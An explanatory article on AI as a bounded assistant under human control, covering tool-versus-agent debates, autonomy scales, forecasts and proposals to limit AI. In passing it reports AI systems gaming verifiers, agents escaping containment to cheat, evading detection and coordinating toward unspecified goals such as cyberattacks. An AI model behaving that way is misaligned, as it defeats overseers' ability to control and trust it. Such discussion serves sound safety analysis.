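# AI as a bounded personal assistant that keeps humans in control

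## What a bounded assistant is

A bounded assistant is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that helps a person with tasks the person sets, within fixed limits on what the system can do and decide. It might draft a letter of complaint, compare insurance policies or put a hospital report into plain language. The person decides whether to send the letter, buy the policy or agree to the treatment. In a future built around such assistants, AI would be part of most people's work and private lives, and people would still set the goals and make the decisions that matter. Human control here means that, in important matters, a person can understand what the system is doing, refuse it, stop it and, where possible, undo it.

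The idea is much older than the technology. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) pictured people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses and judging the results, while computers did the "routinizable work" in between. He thought this arrangement might last 10 years or 500 before machines outdid the human brain at most of its functions.

### Tools and agents

The distinction between a tool and an agent comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the institute assumed a very powerful AI would act in the world to pursue a goal, which ordinary software mostly does not do.

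Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. The program considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the one with the best score. A driver who dislikes the route can look at another, change the settings or ignore the advice.

Karnofsky then described both kinds of program in general terms. Each first calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D. For a route planner, P might be speed of arrival, D the road map and current traffic, and A a particular route. A tool then shows its user what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. An agent instead carries out A. A self-driving taxi with the same route planner is an agent because it drives the route.

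A tool can be as intelligent as an agent, since both do the same calculation. Karnofsky thought that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run as a tool, and that this should be the "default picture" of it. In that exchange, AGI meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The argument for the safety of such a tool is that it has no goal that deceiving its user would serve. It may still make ordinary errors, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong answer first.

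All of this requires that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky recognized that this can be difficult, because a system may need more data to score its options well, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky suggested treating the data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe queries, and having the system propose any further collection to a person. That suits a route planner with the map already loaded, but it works less well for a modern assistant, which has to act before it can answer. To find a cheap flight, for example, it must search airline sites, open pages and sometimes log in. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected more broadly that tool AI would raise similar difficulties of specification and safety, according to the entry on tool AI at the discussion forum LessWrong.

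The meaning of "tool AI" has broadened since 2012, and the term now often covers systems that carry out what a person directs, as long as they do not pursue goals on their own. A bounded assistant is one kind of tool AI in this wider sense. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AI that would replace people, and its chapter *Engineering the future* asks that people stay centrally involved and not delegate key decisions. An assistant that pays an invoice on its user's instruction meets that requirement, though by Karnofsky's definition it is already a small agent.

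People also use "agent" in different senses. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, and that machines currently have none of these. Engineers usually use the word for a system that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. A program that books flights can be an agent in this sense even if it has no intentions.

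### Autonomy, generality and capability

People discussing powerful AI often conflate autonomy, generality and capability. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, and capability is how well it does them. A system can have a lot of one and little of the others.

| Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Example |
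|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Low | High | Low | A small language model |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go |
| High | Low | High | A Waymo self-driving car |
| Fairly high | High | Moderate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with a browser and other tools |
| Low | High | High | A leading 2026 model that only answers questions |
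| High | High | High | A leading 2026 model running as an agent |

The top three examples are Aguirre's. Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which grades systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. It rates ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, as more general than the Waymo car (3 versus 2) but less autonomous (2 versus 4).

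Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a middling 3 for autonomy, since it chooses its moves without supervision, while Aguirre counts it as very controllable. Both descriptions are fair, because nothing AlphaGo does has any effect beyond the board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture this with a separate scale for efficacy, meaning how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. An AI financial adviser that can execute trades worth millions would score much higher on this scale than one that can only recommend trades, even if the two give identical advice.

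A personal assistant has to be fairly general because people's tasks vary so much. It can also be highly capable, but its autonomy has to stay low if the person is to keep making the decisions.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels and names each after the role left to the user. To see the differences, suppose someone wants to book a week in Lisbon in May for under €1,500.

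At level 1, where the user is an *operator*, the traveller runs the search. They pick the dates, open the airline's site and compare hotels, and the agent helps on request, such as by summarising reviews or explaining the baggage rules. It may suggest a cheaper airport unprompted, but it acts on the suggestion only if the traveller agrees.

A *collaborator* (level 2) shares the work. The agent drafts an itinerary and the traveller edits it directly. They might choose the hotel themselves, because they care about the neighbourhood, and leave flights and trains to the agent. The traveller can see the agent's progress throughout, and can take over a half-finished booking if the agent starts filling in the wrong dates.

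At level 3 the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent plans the trip, does most of the searching and asks the traveller about preferences, such as whether a 6 a.m. departure is acceptable or whether a day in Sintra is worth a day less in the city. The traveller can comment, pause the work or have the agent redo a step, but may not be able to take over the booking or edit the itinerary by hand.

The agent contacts an *approver* (level 4) only when it cannot continue alone or reaches a step that needs approval. The traveller can specify these steps, such as payments, before the work starts. The agent shows its plan but doesn't invite comments. A level 3 agent would ask what sort of hotel the traveller likes, but a level 4 agent chooses the flight and hotel itself and asks for approval at checkout.

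The *observer* (level 5) types the request and can then only watch the activity log. The agent books everything and, if the flight sells out during booking, finds another without reporting back. The traveller's only control is an emergency off-switch, which is little use once the agent has paid a non-refundable fare.

A bounded assistant fits easily at levels 1 and 2, and at level 3 as long as the agent brings the large choices back to the person. It plainly does not fit at level 5. Level 4 is doubtful. A traveller who requires the agent to ask before making payments still makes the decisions that cost money, but only if the agent recognises every step that commits the traveller to something. Cancelling an old reservation to make room for a new one, for example, may involve no payment. Feng and colleagues list how to reliably detect consequential actions as an open question for level 4 agents.

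Actual products often span several levels. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed 30 widely used agents on this scale, based on their public documentation as of the end of 2025. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing assistant, ranged from level 2 to level 4 and required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser, ran at levels 4 to 5, and users could not easily intervene before it finished. The same chat window can also lead to either a plain answer or a series of actions on the web, so users may not anticipate which of their requests will have effects in the world, as Staufer and colleagues point out.

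The labels are easy to confuse because Feng's scale is based on the user's role, while another is based on the AI's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two. "AI as a consultant" is a modest level at which the system contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas "user as a consultant", in Feng's scale, describes an agent that does most of the job.

### Two meanings of "bounded"

An assistant can be bounded by ability or by permission. A small language model is bounded by ability, since no change of settings would enable it to run a company. An assistant is bounded by permission when it could do more but somebody has decided that it may not.

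In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn this difference into a procedure for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Reviewers first assess an agent's technical capability on a five-level scale, which sets the maximum autonomy they can allow. They then choose how much to allow within that limit by asking how much harm the agent could cause, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable for them. At the lowest permitted level, the agent performs single tasks on a person's command. If even that is too risky, the company should not deploy the system without redesigning it.

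In this scheme, how much autonomy an agent should have depends largely on whether its actions can be reversed. People can roll back the changes a coding agent saves to a version-controlled archive, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues compare agents to human employees, who may be fully able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval first. They report applying the procedure to one of their own data engineering agents, which they rated as highly capable and deliberately held to a lower level of autonomy. This is a single case inside one company, but it shows that an organisation can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability.

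Some of an assistant's limits come from its permissions rather than its ability. For example, an assistant may be unable to pay for anything only because nobody has connected it to a payment system. Feng and colleagues distinguish this kind of restriction from autonomy. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision, while another with many tools may stop regularly for its user's feedback. Designers can therefore bound an assistant by withholding tools, requiring approval, or both, without weakening the underlying model.

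For most of the history of AI, assistants were bounded by their limited ability, whether or not anyone wanted that, and small models still are. This is no longer true of the strongest systems. As of December 2026, they work alone or in large teams of agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

How much such a model does unsupervised now depends heavily on the product around it. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, yet they covered every level from 1 to 5. Breeze, HubSpot's business software, uses only OpenAI's models and reaches level 5 when triggered by an event such as a database change. OpenAI's own ChatGPT stays at level 1 in ordinary conversation. The strongest systems will serve as bounded assistants only if developers, users or governments hold them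 to limits, which those same parties could later relax.

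## The view that AI will stay an assistant without being limited

Some people expect AI to remain an assistant even if nobody limits it, for two separate reasons. The technical argument is that improvement in models will slow sharply before they can replace people, so they will only be able to help. The social argument is that even very capable AI will spread slowly through workplaces, and people will stay in control of it because directing AI will become a large part of their work. A breakthrough in the laboratory would refute the technical argument but not the social one, so the two need different evidence.

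### If capability levels off

A detailed version of the technical argument is "Plateau", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG assumes that developers will use up the high-quality internet material they train models on, and that extra computing power will then bring less and less improvement. In the scenario, artificial training data proves costly and ineffective.

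Developers then rely on trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, and a program called a verifier grades each attempt. This works for calculus, or for confirming that an online order went through. But every field needs its own verifier, and models often learn to pass the verifier without mastering the task. Skill at checkable tasks therefore does not transfer to work in general. Agents lose track during long jobs, and private funding for ever-larger data centres runs out.

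AI adoption in Plateau is steady but unspectacular, because fitting AI into a complicated business takes years of customisation, security review and staff training. In the happier of its two endings, the leading company's last giant training run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash. By 2029 people see AI as just another tool. Doctors cross-check its recommendations, and scheduling assistants have hard-coded safeguards against double-booking. CFG writes less about jobs, but it expects content creators to work with AI tools rather than be replaced by them.

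In the other ending, the same training run succeeds. Rivals learn the method, and one of them releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Even in CFG's account, whether AI stays an assistant depends on the result of one experiment.

"Slow Burn", from *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), puts the slowdown later, after 2028. It results from scarce computing power, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. In this scenario, AI in 2030 handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant, and it beats experts in fields such as software engineering, where a program can check the answer. Skilled people are still better at setting goals, negotiating, building relationships and making sensitive judgements.

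In Slow Burn, job losses fall mainly on junior staff who do routine work, and some firms hire fewer people. Many office workers spend the day managing several agents and checking on them occasionally. Organisations use AI widely but often restrict what it can access and what it can do alone, because of legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition.

Some of those restrictions limit what AI is allowed to do rather than what it can do, so weakness is not the only reason AI stays an assistant in Slow Burn. GO-Science gives the scenario the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. GO-Science does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is.

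### The record of progress

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task in a large set takes a human expert. They then have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. In its usual form the curve is:

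log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

The number *a* is higher for more able models, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the model succeeds half the time, the left side is zero, so log *t* = *a*/*b*. That value of *t* is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

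GO-Science, citing METR, reports that the length of software tasks the leading models can complete with partial reliability rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. It cautions that this does not imply the same autonomy in other work.

METR's earlier set of tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. METR added much longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from the news site The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Because the set of tasks changed, the rise from 12 hours to a week is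 only a rough guide to how fast that length is growing.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same difficulty each time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early rise in time horizons less impressive, but it matters little for the later rise, because beyond half an hour longer tasks are harder for AI.

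Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI used a method from unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

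The leading models scored under 1% in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve completely. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Models still do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. CFG correctly predicted that progress would be faster on tasks that can be checked automatically.

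CFG was wrong about the plateau. In its timeline, progress had flattened by late 2026 and investors had withdrawn. Instead, the time horizon kept doubling, and the AI company Anthropic had what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster IPO". The record to 2026 cannot refute Slow Burn, because its slowdown comes after 2028. But by then models would have learned to finish week-long tasks, and a slowdown would not take that ability away. A plateau is therefore now a poor reason to expect AI to stay an assistant. The remaining argument is that AI has weak judgement, and it holds only if that weakness lasts.

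### Why very capable AI might still be an assistant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the social argument, which doesn't depend on AI progress reaching a plateau. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a transformative tool, like electricity and the internet, that people can and should control. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades and think people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

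The delay comes from the number of stages between a new model and a changed economy. Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate these stages with programming. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies then build it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Next, some individuals start making simple apps with it. People and organisations adapt more deeply only after that, for instance by moving to software tailored to each person. A better model does little to speed up a stage that depends on staff training, a new law or agreement among many parties. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which is stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

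AI may also speed up steps that aren't the main source of delay. Even if it finds promising drugs faster, companies still have to run clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work AI is good at, so the remaining delays are usually in other kinds of work.

They distrust headline figures about AI use for a similar reason. Almost a year after "thinking" models first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These numbers are old for the field, but they show that AI can be widely available well before many people use it seriously.

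Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI spreads, more and more of people's work will be controlling it. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes an interview in which Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the "interstitial tasks" in between, such as working out what to do next. For example, an AI could draft a tenancy agreement from a brief, while a person notices that the landlord and the tenant understood the deal differently. Narayanan thinks people are very unlikely to hand over such work, because of "unknown unknowns".

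This view doesn't require AI to be weak. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, or making sure its aims match theirs. Many of the limits they rely on lie outside the model, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. They treat this claim about control as separate from their economic case. Someone could accept that adoption will be slow and still doubt that control will be easy.

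#### Their position in 2026

Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past (*What will be left for us to work on?*, keynote, July 2026). His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

In a post that September, Narayanan predicted that even if AI did every task in most office jobs, there would be no sudden break, because people would still do the work that nobody can turn into a task. He calls this human bottleneck essential for staying in control, though people need not check every task if they can oversee the whole process at enough points. A closed loop of AI research could remove those points, and he considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses. Narayanan, a leading defender of the view that AI can stay a tool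 without drastic limits, thus now favours limiting one use of it. The matter is fairly pressing. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

Two months later Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but say that slow human and organisational change will hold back the effects. They also want to remove some of the obstacles. They criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, and ask how regulators could make drug testing faster.

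This is in tension with Narayanan's defence of the human bottleneck. A slow approval step may be pointless delay, or it may be the only chance a person has to say no. Reformed institutions could perhaps drop the pointless steps and keep the others, but someone would have to assess each step individually.

In *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, a critic accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but argues that this would not show AI to be a normal technology like electricity. The objection is fair, because a few years of slow adoption would fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's account and one in which adoption speeds up sharply once AI is reliable enough.

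### Evidence on adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's view should be judged by what happens to people once AI can do their tasks. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 do not count against it, as the two had written a year earlier that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Continued progress does not support it either.

Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is strong at it and firms took it up early. By September 2026, according to Narayanan, many companies and teams had AI writing close to 100% of their code. They still needed engineers, though many people had expected engineers to be obsolete by then. They released software moderately faster but had problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout, and it was unclear whether users were better off. Narayanan has a theory to defend, however, and does not say how many engineers firms will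 want in five years.

GO-Science reports that ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Most of them could still be using it lightly, since these figures don't measure how much each person uses it.

Better AI can also make a person faster without taking over the job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that adapts an AI model to a new use. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two assistants, so it doesn't show whether the person was still needed.

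Other findings suggest that people are still needed, at least for now. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. In a trial by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

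These two results support the social argument less than they appear to. They show people keeping work because AI does it badly, and AI may learn to do it well. If that is the main reason people are still involved, the social argument depends on AI's limits and has the same problem as the levelling-off argument. To avoid depending on those limits, it needs cases where AI is good enough and people stay in charge anyway. The engineers are the closest example, although they too may be staying in charge partly because of the problems with AI-written code.

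Narayanan and Kapoor made one testable prediction about AI's abilities, which is that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction has held so far, but narrowly. On general forecasting questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

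### The same capability with people in or out

Two GO-Science scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", separate what AI can do from what people let it do. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by about 2030 and can automate most of what a remote worker does. It completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, with only high-level direction from people. GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5. "Slow Burn" is included for comparison.

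| | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Adoption | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Displacement of workers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Security | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Spread of leading AI among companies and countries | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| International cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks. They review what AI produces, deal with clients and colleagues, and set strategy for teams of agents. Most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff drastically, new jobs appear, and overall unemployment stays stable. This is close to the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But many workers lose cognitive skills, and many depend on AI so completely that they struggle when it fails.

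In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. An AI worker is far cheaper than a human one, and competition from start-ups built around AI pushes slower firms to accept the legal risks. Only half of displaced workers find new jobs. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, while experts remain in demand. Agents carry out whole projects, and people keep the final say only over high-level strategy. Even there, people overrule AI less and less, so their influence shrinks although they formally retain the decision.

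AI is equally capable in GO-Science's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, so something else must explain the difference between them. GO-Science gives social, legal and practical reasons why people stay involved in Augmented Growth. One practical reason is that firms cannot get enough computing power to automate everything. In Transformation Economy, more efficient software and a larger supply of energy and chips have made AI cheap for most uses. This should worry anyone who relies on slow adoption to keep people in control, because a shortage can end without anyone deciding that people should have less control.

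GO-Science built the scenarios by combining different answers to the same uncertainties, so they are not evidence that either future is likely. They do show that forecasting what AI will be able to do is not enough to predict whether people will still be doing the work. GO-Science does not expect even Augmented Growth to be secure. It warns that as society gets used to very capable AI, the reasons for keeping a person involved may stop applying to more and more occupations.

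## The view that people should choose to keep AI a tool

In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, cheap computing and competition are enough to push people out of most decisions, so people would have to limit AI deliberately to keep those decisions. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, makes a detailed case for such limits. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He expects AI to go well beyond human ability if companies continue as they are, and he wants governments to stop them before that happens. He argues that AI kept below that level could still do most of what people want from it.

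### Three properties together

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. A full AGI would match or exceed the most capable people on all three. He thinks the danger comes from combining them, because that combination makes people so effective and would let a machine replace them completely.

A system with only two of the properties still needs a person to supply the third. A program that can answer any legal question but does nothing unasked needs a lawyer to decide what to file. A self-driving car acts alone and drives well, but it cannot run the taxi firm. A system with all three could do the lawyer's or the taxi manager's job without a person there to notice when it went wrong. Its behaviour would also be hard to predict, since training rewards an AI system for reaching an objective without specifying how.

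*Keep the Future Human* turns this into a graded rule. Systems with one of the three properties are the least troubling. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and need "major efforts to manage". Nobody should build a system with all three at full strength. Aguirre calls this prohibition closing the gates, and would enforce it through legal liability and caps on computing power. He accepts that tools can be dangerous too, but contrasts a chainsaw, which can cause terrible injuries but has no purposes of its own, with a pet tiger.

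Developers could also build broad assistants out of limited parts. Aguirre proposes composite systems, in which several AI models and ordinary programs work together in ways people can monitor. In a household assistant, one model might read the post, a narrow program compare energy prices and a third component fill in forms, and the user could see what passes between them. The whole system would be general and capable, though each part would fall well short of AGI. People would make the important decisions, and developers would have to guarantee limits on anything the system did alone.

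When Aguirre wrote the essay in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, so keeping AI a tool mostly meant not building autonomy. Autonomy has since caught up, so keeping AI a tool now means removing autonomy from products people already use. Companies and customers will resist that more than they would have resisted a limit on something that did not yet exist. Aguirre also judged tools "probably manageable" only while they stayed about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025.

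### What waiting keeps and what it costs

*Keep the Future Human* claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything" people want from AI. Aguirre points out that people have barely begun to use the systems they have, and that narrow systems already outperform people at tasks such as playing games. He also thinks the world has plenty of experts. He says nuclear physics does not need an artificial physicist because it has real ones who could do more with better tools.

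That last argument looks weaker after the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days. It is hard to see how people directing every step could have matched that pace. Keeping AI a tool may slow progress less in medicine, where clinical trials would still take years.

Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would come later, which he calls "a real cost", but he argues that new treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society. Even without AGI, he expects a great many people to lose work over a number of years, though machines would replace fewer jobs outright. Some form of basic income or shared assets would probably be necessary. Automation would make some goods cheaper and others more expensive, and he finds it "deeply unclear" whether people who lose out from rising inequality would be better off overall.

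Aguirre's main argument for accepting these costs is that a decision to wait can be reversed. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools cannot, people can build it once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit. If they build it too early and lose control, they may not get a second chance. Aguirre allows that humanity might one day choose to create AI that is less like a tool and more like a wise benefactor, provided that humanity as a whole makes the decision.

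In symbols, waiting is worthwhile when

*r* × *V* > *c* × *T*

where *V* is the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, *r* is how much waiting reduces the chance of one, *c* is the yearly cost of doing without AGI and *T* is the number of years. Because *V* is enormous, even a small *r* can justify a long delay. The argument therefore depends on whether *r* is above zero by any useful amount. Waiting reduces the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer and if their rivals wait too. The cost also falls very unevenly. Someone who dies of a disease that AGI would have cured does not get to enjoy the benefits later, and "almost everyone" is a comfortable phrase only for people who can expect to live through the delay.

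### The Tool AI pathway to 2035

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) tries to picture the world that such a choice would produce. The nonprofit, which studies emerging technologies, published two scenarios that extend to 2035, one about Tool AI and one about decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, wrote both scenarios, and revised them through several rounds of feedback. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

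In the Tool AI scenario, developers focus on advanced systems that people can control, many of them narrow. Scientists use these tools to work faster, but the tools do not replace their judgement. In other work, too, AI assists people and does not act on its own. There is still a great deal of automation. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and they pay dividends to citizens, though poverty persists. A society that keeps AI a tool can evidently still need a new way to share income, which fits Aguirre's expectation of job losses.

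Foresight also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to write questions about milestones in each scenario. The questions stay open until 2030, so people can compare parts of the pathway with actual events. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents Tool AI as giving priority to human oversight and democratic control. Erkers also discusses the compromise between safety and speed in the episode.

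Nearly all the experts Foresight Institute interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. Foresight lists 13 people who contributed to this scenario through interviews or feedback. They include Aguirre and researchers at Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, so the preference extends to people inside the companies that build the most powerful AI. The result is a sign of interest among well-informed people, but the group was small and Foresight chose its members, so it doesn't count as a poll.

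The result surprised a reader of Foresight's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the reader's own surveys, a ban on AI agents had won little support on LessWrong and one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader added that those surveys implied a permanent ban, and that a temporary one might have done better. Erkers replied that the interviewees did see Tool AI as "mostly interim" and liked it because AGI would remain possible later, after society had adapted to tools and prepared for something stronger. She thought their answers might have been very different if the question had been about locking in Tool AI forever.

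Both findings can be true, since a person may want AI to remain a tool for ten years and still oppose a permanent ban. But a temporary limit needs a rule for ending it. Without one, people who agree on the limit today could disagree about when it has served its purpose, and companies would have a strong incentive to say it already has.

### A zone between useful and dangerous

Aguirre's rule limits one or two broad properties of AI. A related proposal concerns particular skills, and whether AI could be capable enough to bring large benefits but still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

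An AI system's abilities can be plotted on a chart with an axis for each skill, such as chemistry, programming or persuasion. Some combinations of skills would deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Some would let a system do enormous damage that nobody could interrupt. The "Goldilocks zone" contains the combinations that would provide those benefits without making that damage possible. Systems inside it would probably be very strong at some things and weak at others. For example, a model for drug research could learn a lot of biology and chemistry without learning the politics and psychology it would need to manipulate people.

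Because nobody can measure these thresholds exactly, the proposal adds a second protection. People must be able to stop the system if its effects start to look dangerous, and the less certain they are about its abilities, the more reliable the means of stopping it must be. This assumes that harm will be visible before it becomes unacceptable, and that developers understand the field the system works in. The proposal therefore rules out handing over AI safety research as a whole, although a system might do parts of it that people can check.

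In some fields, useful skills are hard to separate from dangerous ones. An AI psychotherapist has to be good at changing how people think, which would also make it good at manipulating them. Medical research and software for life-critical systems have similar problems.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that the zone exists for at least one task, because it has been valuable to biologists and could not take control of anything. We can infer little from it about a personal assistant, which has to read, write and plan across most areas of life. The case for a broader zone rested partly on how uneven language models were in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. But nobody designed those gaps, and such gaps can close quickly. In 2026, the gap between people and the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 largely closed.

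Whether an AI can be good at some skills and remain weak at others is an empirical question, and human intelligence offers evidence both ways. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common ability. Yet someone with dyslexia can struggle to read and be excellent at everything else.

To show that a Goldilocks zone exists for assistants, a developer would need a system that does a wide range of useful work but remains poor at dangerous skills such as hacking and manipulation, even after skilled testers have tried hard to bring them out. The system would also have to remain poor at them after being given new tools or further training. The tests have to cover the whole product, because a model that is harmless alone can become dangerous inside a program that lets it plan and act. If training for useful skills consistently improved the dangerous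 ones too, that would be evidence against the zone. The answer may differ by field. There may be plenty of room in protein research and almost none in programming, where finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

### Removing goals instead of limiting power

Karnofsky argued that a tool would be safe because it would have no goal to advance by deceiving its user. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that current training methods produce such tools. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people who had goals. Developers then reward the answers that evaluators like. Either step could teach a model to influence people, even if the model only answers questions.

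Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

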